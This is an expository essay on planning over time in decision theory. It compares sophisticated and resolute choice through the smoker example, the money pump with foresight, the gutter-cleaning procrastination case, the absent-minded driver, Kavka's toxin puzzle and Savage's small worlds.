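A sophisticated planner first predicts what she would do tomorrow. Since she would keep smoking, smoking tonight is worth 0 to her and refusing is worth 6, so she refuses. Strotz (1955) proposed this approach in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* for people who can't bind their future selves. They should discard any plan they would not carry out and choose the best of the rest. Peter Hammond developed the idea in 1976 with a similar example of a potential addict.

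A resolute planner adopts the plan of smoking one cigarette and stopping, and keeps to it, which is worth 10. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who championed resolute choice, holds in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has at the time of choice. On his view, adopting the plan changes what the smoker prefers tomorrow, so the last column of the table no longer describes her and she can keep to the plan without acting against her preferences.

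A sophisticated planner who could pay a friend 1 to keep cigarettes away from her tomorrow would do so and end up with 9. Ulysses did much the same when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. A resolute planner saves the 1 because she sticks to her plan without help.

The three methods often agree. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) cites a standard result about agents that remember everything they have learned and done. If such an agent's preferences don't change, a plan is best at the outset if and only if it stays best at every point the agent reaches. The result assumes that nobody responds to the agent's policy, so it does not cover Newcomb's problem.

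### Working backwards

Sophisticated choice looks circular, because what it is rational to do now depends on what it will be rational to do later. But if there is a last choice, the agent can work that one out without predicting anything. It can then work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Each step refers only to later steps, so the definition is well-founded, like the definition of the factorial. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, makes the same point about his own recursive definition of a strategy's value, which starts from the last act that the agent's model includes. (Ties need an extra rule. If the smoker would be indifferent tomorrow between stopping and carrying on, tonight's calculation has no answer until she decides how she would break the tie.)

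A well-founded calculation can still serve the agent badly. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, considers someone whose preferences run in a circle. Say that a collector owns painting x, but prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, in each case by enough to pay $1 for the swap. A dealer offers her y for x, then z for y, then x for z, at $1 each, and leaves as soon as she refuses. She knows all this and reasons backwards:

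1. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers x to z.
2. If she accepts the second offer, she will therefore end up with x and be $3 poorer. If she refuses, she keeps y and is $1 poorer, which she prefers. So she would refuse.
3. If she accepts the first offer, she will end up with y for $1. She prefers this to keeping x, so she accepts.

She makes one swap that she is happy with. Now suppose the dealer is persistent and makes three offers whatever happens, repeating any offer she refuses. She would accept the last offer, whichever painting she owned by then. At the second offer, she knows that she will swap again later in any case, so accepting means one more swap in total than refusing. She always prefers one more swap, because she thinks each painting in the circle is better than the one before. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. Although she foresees all of this,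 she makes all three swaps and ends up with x again, $3 poorer.

A resolute collector would look at the four outcomes, pick one and stick to the plan that leads to it. She would presumably not pick x with a loss of $3 when she could keep x without the loss. This works only if she considers at least one of the four worth choosing, even though for each one she prefers another of the four.

A well-known objection to working backwards is that an agent who has already made a mistake may have no reason to expect to reason well afterwards. In the first version of the story, the collector gets the third offer only if she has accepted the second, which her reasoning tells her to refuse. Rabinowicz replies that this doubt doesn't matter here, because the third offer is the last and she can answer it without predicting anything. In a long series of offers, the doubt could undermine her confidence in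 her later choices, which would make her predictions unreliable but not circular.

### Plans with no last step

The calculation starts from the last choice, so it can't begin if there isn't one. Suppose an agent has to clean a gutter and can do it on any day. The effort counts as a loss of 10 on the day the agent does it, but as a loss of only 5 when the agent considers doing it on a future day. Each day of delay adds a loss of 3. On any given day, the total loss is 10 for cleaning the gutter now, 8 for doing it tomorrow, 11 for doing it in two days, and more for later days. Never doing it is worst of all. So the agent will wait only if it expects to do the job tomorrow.

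When there is a deadline, the agent gets a definite plan by working backwards from it. The table shows what the agent would do each day if the gutter were still dirty.

| Deadline | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Clean | Wait | Clean | Wait | Clean | |
| Day 6 | Wait | Clean | Wait | Clean | Wait | Clean |

If there is no deadline, the choice on day 1 depends on the choice on day 2, which depends on the choice on day 3, and so on forever. "Clean on odd days" and "clean on even days" are both self-consistent, since an agent following either plan never has a reason to depart from it. A third self-consistent plan is to clean with probability 0.6 each day. If the agent waits today, it expects the job to take another 1/0.6 = 5/3 days, so the expected cost of waiting is 5 + 3 × 5/3 = 10, the same as cleaning today.

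An agent that chooses the best self-consistent plan afresh each day will never clean the gutter. On day 1 the best such plan is "clean on even days", which costs 8. On day 2 it is "clean on odd days", because that plan now puts the job off until day 3.

With a small change to the example, no plan is self-consistent unless there is a deadline. Suppose delay carries no penalty, but never cleaning the gutter carries a penalty of 20. The agent should now wait if it will clean on any later day, and clean today if it never will. With a deadline, it waits until the last day. Without one, suppose it plans to clean on some day, say day 7. It must then expect not to clean on any later day, or it would wait on day 7. But if it reached day 8 without cleaning, it would expect never to clean afterwards, so it should clean that day. A plan never to clean also fails, because the agent should then clean today.

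Randomising doesn't help either. If the agent is certain to clean eventually from any day onwards, it should wait every day, and then it never cleans. If there is some day after which it might never clean, the chance that it never cleans after day n approaches 1 as n grows. It should therefore clean for certain on some distant day, which contradicts the assumption that it might never clean.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo published a paradox with this structure in 1993. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and each says that everyone further back is saying something untrue. Nobody refers to themselves, either directly or through a chain of references. In the gutter problem, likewise, each day's reasons concern only later choices, so Gaifman's ban on reasons that refer to the choice being made would not exclude it.

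### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can make an agent doubt its plan even when there are only two choices and its preferences stay the same. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man driving home at night. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he sleeps in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

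The driver's policy has to treat both exits the same way, though he may randomise separately at each. "Continue at the first exit and leave at the second" would be ideal, but he can't follow it. Spohn gives the example of someone who has lost his glasses. The fastest plan would be to look in the office if he left them in the office and in the fridge if he left them in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where he left them.

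Let p be the probability that the driver continues at an exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

Now he sees an exit. If he made the trip many times with this policy, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time. Three out of every five exits he reached would be first exits, so he assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. This probability depends on his policy, and is 1/(1 + p) if he continues past each exit with probability p.

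Suppose he reconsiders the whole plan, keeping 0.6 fixed. If he is at the first exit, a policy of p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Altogether it is worth

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. At p = 2/3 it is 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit.

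Alternatively, he can reconsider only what to do at this exit, assuming that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other.

| Act at this exit | If it is the first (0.6) | If it is the second (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two acts are worth the same, so continuing with probability 2/3 is as good as anything else he could do, and no other policy passes this test.

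The first calculation becomes circular when the driver changes p for both exits but keeps the belief he worked out from the old p. If he followed p = 1/3, he would be at the first exit with probability 3/4, not 0.6. Correcting the belief and recalculating gives p = 1/2, then 5/12, and eventually the fixed point 4/9, where the belief and the plan are consistent. But for a driver setting out, p = 4/9 has an expected payoff of only about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the original plan. In the second calculation, the belief and the expected behaviour at the other exit come from the same policy. The driver varies only his present act, which can't affect whether he has already passed an exit.

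The circularity is easier to see if he can't randomise. Suppose his plan is always to continue. He then has a 1/2 probability of being at each exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if his plan is to leave, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue. Whichever plan he assumes he has, he concludes that he should do the opposite.

Letting the belief in the first calculation change along with p doesn't restore the original plan either. The value of a policy at an exit is then 2V(p)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. This formula averages the payoff over exits reached, so it favours policies that reach fewer exits, whereas the driver wants the highest average payoff per trip.

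Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox and defend the second calculation. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him, and knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they add that the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the time of action. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also holds that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

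The second calculation depends on how the driver forms his belief about which exit he is at. He could instead count each trip once and divide its weight equally among the exits he reaches. He would then assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, and continuing would be worth about 1.67, compared with 1.33 for leaving.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that with the belief of 0.6, or its equivalent in other problems, every best policy passes the test of varying only the present act. But inferior policies can pass too, so passing doesn't show that a policy is best. For example, another forgetful driver comes to two identical junctions and gets 2 for turning right at both, 1 for turning left at both, and 0 otherwise. If his policy is to turn left, changing only the present turn would lower his payoff from 1 to 0, so the policy passes even though always turning right would get him 2. Aumann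 and colleagues accept that he can coordinate his two turns only before he sets out.

In a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he would face identical circumstances at the other exit. They imagine a program that advises him at each exit, then lets him type Y to follow the advice or N to replace it permanently with some other probability of continuing. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement is 1/3, typing N seems worth 1.8 and typing Y 1.6. Only a program that recommends continuing with probability 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N.

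This test seems a poor reason to prefer 4/9. The comparison assumes that the driver typed Y at any earlier exit. If he is disposed to type N, he will do so at the first exit of every trip and average V(1/3) = 1 instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves acknowledge that it is easy to find another test that 4/9 would fail.

### The toxin puzzle

The driver could form his plan, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 in which even forming the plan is difficult. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. The payment depends only on whether a brain scanner detects the intention, so the person can keep the money without drinking.

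Suppose she would pay $500 to avoid the sickness. In V(π, σ), let π be what she does at noon and σ be what the scanner finds she intends. Then V(drink, drink) is $9,500, V(don't drink, don't drink) is $0 and V(don't drink, drink) is $10,000. Drinking is policy-optimal but not ratifiable, like taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

A sophisticated planner foresees that at noon she will have nothing to gain by drinking, so she expects not to drink. It is hard to see how she could sincerely intend something she is sure she won't do, so she gets nothing. A resolute planner forms the intention, drinks and is $9,500 better off. A naive planner does best, because she sincerely plans to drink, collects the money and then changes her mind at noon. But nobody can choose to be naive about something they already know, and anyone who remembers changing her mind the first time would find it hard to form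 the same sincere plan again.

Spohn thinks that a rational person can win the money and will drink the toxin, for the same reason that he now favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In his reflexive decision theory, an agent's causal model includes her own decision situations, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to her decisions. If she decides only at noon, the scanner detects no intention and she has no reason to drink. But if she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the later drinking, so deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing.

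Such a model represents the agent's present situation and also includes that situation as one of its parts, so it seems to have to contain itself. Spohn avoids this by making the part a smaller model, which leaves out the present decision and the probabilities that the agent assigns to its present acts. Leaving out the decision removes the common cause of drinking and the scanner's reading, so we draw an arrow from drinking to the reading. The arrow points backwards in time, but it only records that one decision would produce both. The agent compares its options in the smaller model. The larger model adds the agent's belief that it is in this situation and whatever follows from that belief.

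The result keeps Spohn's old ban on using probabilities for present acts in deliberation. An agent can still assign probabilities to its later acts, since it can predict them from the situations in which it expects to decide.

The solution works only if the decision before midnight is final. Spohn says that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and that someone who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. This may fairly describe firm resolve, but it does not show that a rational person can always achieve such resolve, and it gives her no reason to drink if she does reconsider at noon.

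Spohn says of the correct general rule for problems with several decisions, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows". He suggests working backwards while allowing the agent to settle several acts at once, which would combine sophisticated and resolute choice. In *Strategic Rationality*, he also proposes that agents judge which of their possible future situations are superior or inferior. They should seek situations in which they will be better informed and guard against those in which they will have forgotten things or been brainwashed. The former smoker can reasonably regard tomorrow's craving as an inferior state and take precautions. It is harder to justify binding the person in the toxin puzzle, because at noon she will know everything she knew at midnight and want the same things.

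### Is it irrational not to be resolute?

One objection to resolute choice is that it changes the problem. If an agent can settle all its acts now, the decision tree should show a single choice at the start. Rabinowicz rejects this objection because a resolute agent still faces each later choice and could depart from the plan.

His own objection is that resoluteness is a form of self-control, which people have in varying degrees and which rationality does not require. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. The smoker's knowledge of whether she can keep to a plan affects which decision she has reason to make tonight, but she can decide rationally even if she knows that she can't keep to one.

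Rabinowicz compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared savings. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. If the couple start with x, a dealer can get the wife to pay to trade x for y, the husband to pay to trade y for z, and the wife to pay to trade z for x. They end up with x again and less money, although neither has circular preferences and each acts sensibly. It would be better for them to coordinate, but we would not call either of them irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the same goes for someone whose choices at different times fail to fit together.

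The comparison is less convincing for the toxin puzzle, where the person wants the same things throughout. McClennen could say she has every reason to treat her earlier decision as her own. But at noon she has already won or lost the money, and it is not obvious why having made a useful plan should still make drinking worthwhile. Parfit's distinction also applies here, since it can be rational to acquire an intention that it would be irrational to act on.

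Rabinowicz suggests a compromise that he calls wise choice. The agent considers which plans it would carry out if it adopted them, and chooses the best of those. A resolute smoker can smoke one cigarette and stop, while a less resolute one should refuse the cigarette. This is not circular, because the agent can test each plan without knowing which one it will adopt. Unlike the sophisticated planner, the agent allows for the effect that adopting a plan may have on its later choices. Under wise choice, a person who knows that her resolutions hold can therefore accept the scientist's offer and drink, but the view does not imply that her resolutions ought to hold.

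### One plan for a whole life

In the most ambitious version of policy selection, an agent would make all its choices at once. L. J. Savage considered this ideal in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), under the proverb "Look before you leap". A person who followed the proverb to its extreme would consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in full detail, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond anyone, not because the person might later regret his choice. He thought that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

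Working backwards from the last choice is much easier than comparing every policy. Suppose that every day for ten days an agent learns one of two things and then chooses one of two acts. By the tenth day there are 1,024 possible sequences of observations, and over the ten days there are 2,046 points at which a policy has to specify an act. That makes 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶. An agent that works backwards has only 699,050 choices to examine, even if it keeps track of its own past acts as well as its observations. If the agent has stable preferences and a perfect memory, and nobody predicts its policy, working backwards leads to a policy as good as the best of the 10⁶¹⁶.

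A plan for a whole life would also have to cover all the thinking that the person will do later. A policy assigns acts to observations, but people also change their minds because they have worked something out. The planner would have to do all that thinking in advance, or some entries in the plan would have to be "think about it then, and do whatever seems best". Such an entry does not specify an act, but the agent can value it by predicting how the later deliberation will turn out. Spohn remarks that in such cases choosing a strategy and predicting one's future acts amount to the same thing. The agent then makes one choice and forecasts the others, as a sophisticated planner does, instead of choosing its whole life in advance.

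Savage's remedy was to divide life into "small worlds", limited problems that a person can consider separately, such as whether to hold a picnic on Saturday. He thought choosing a suitable small world was a matter of judgment and experience, and that nobody could state complete and precise rules for it.

An agent that uses a small-world model must still predict its own later choices. Spohn points out in *Strategic Rationality* that a value the model treats as basic may be an expected value that depends on things the model leaves out. For example, the smoker's value of 6 for refusing the cigarette covers everything that may happen afterwards, including whether she refuses again at the next party.
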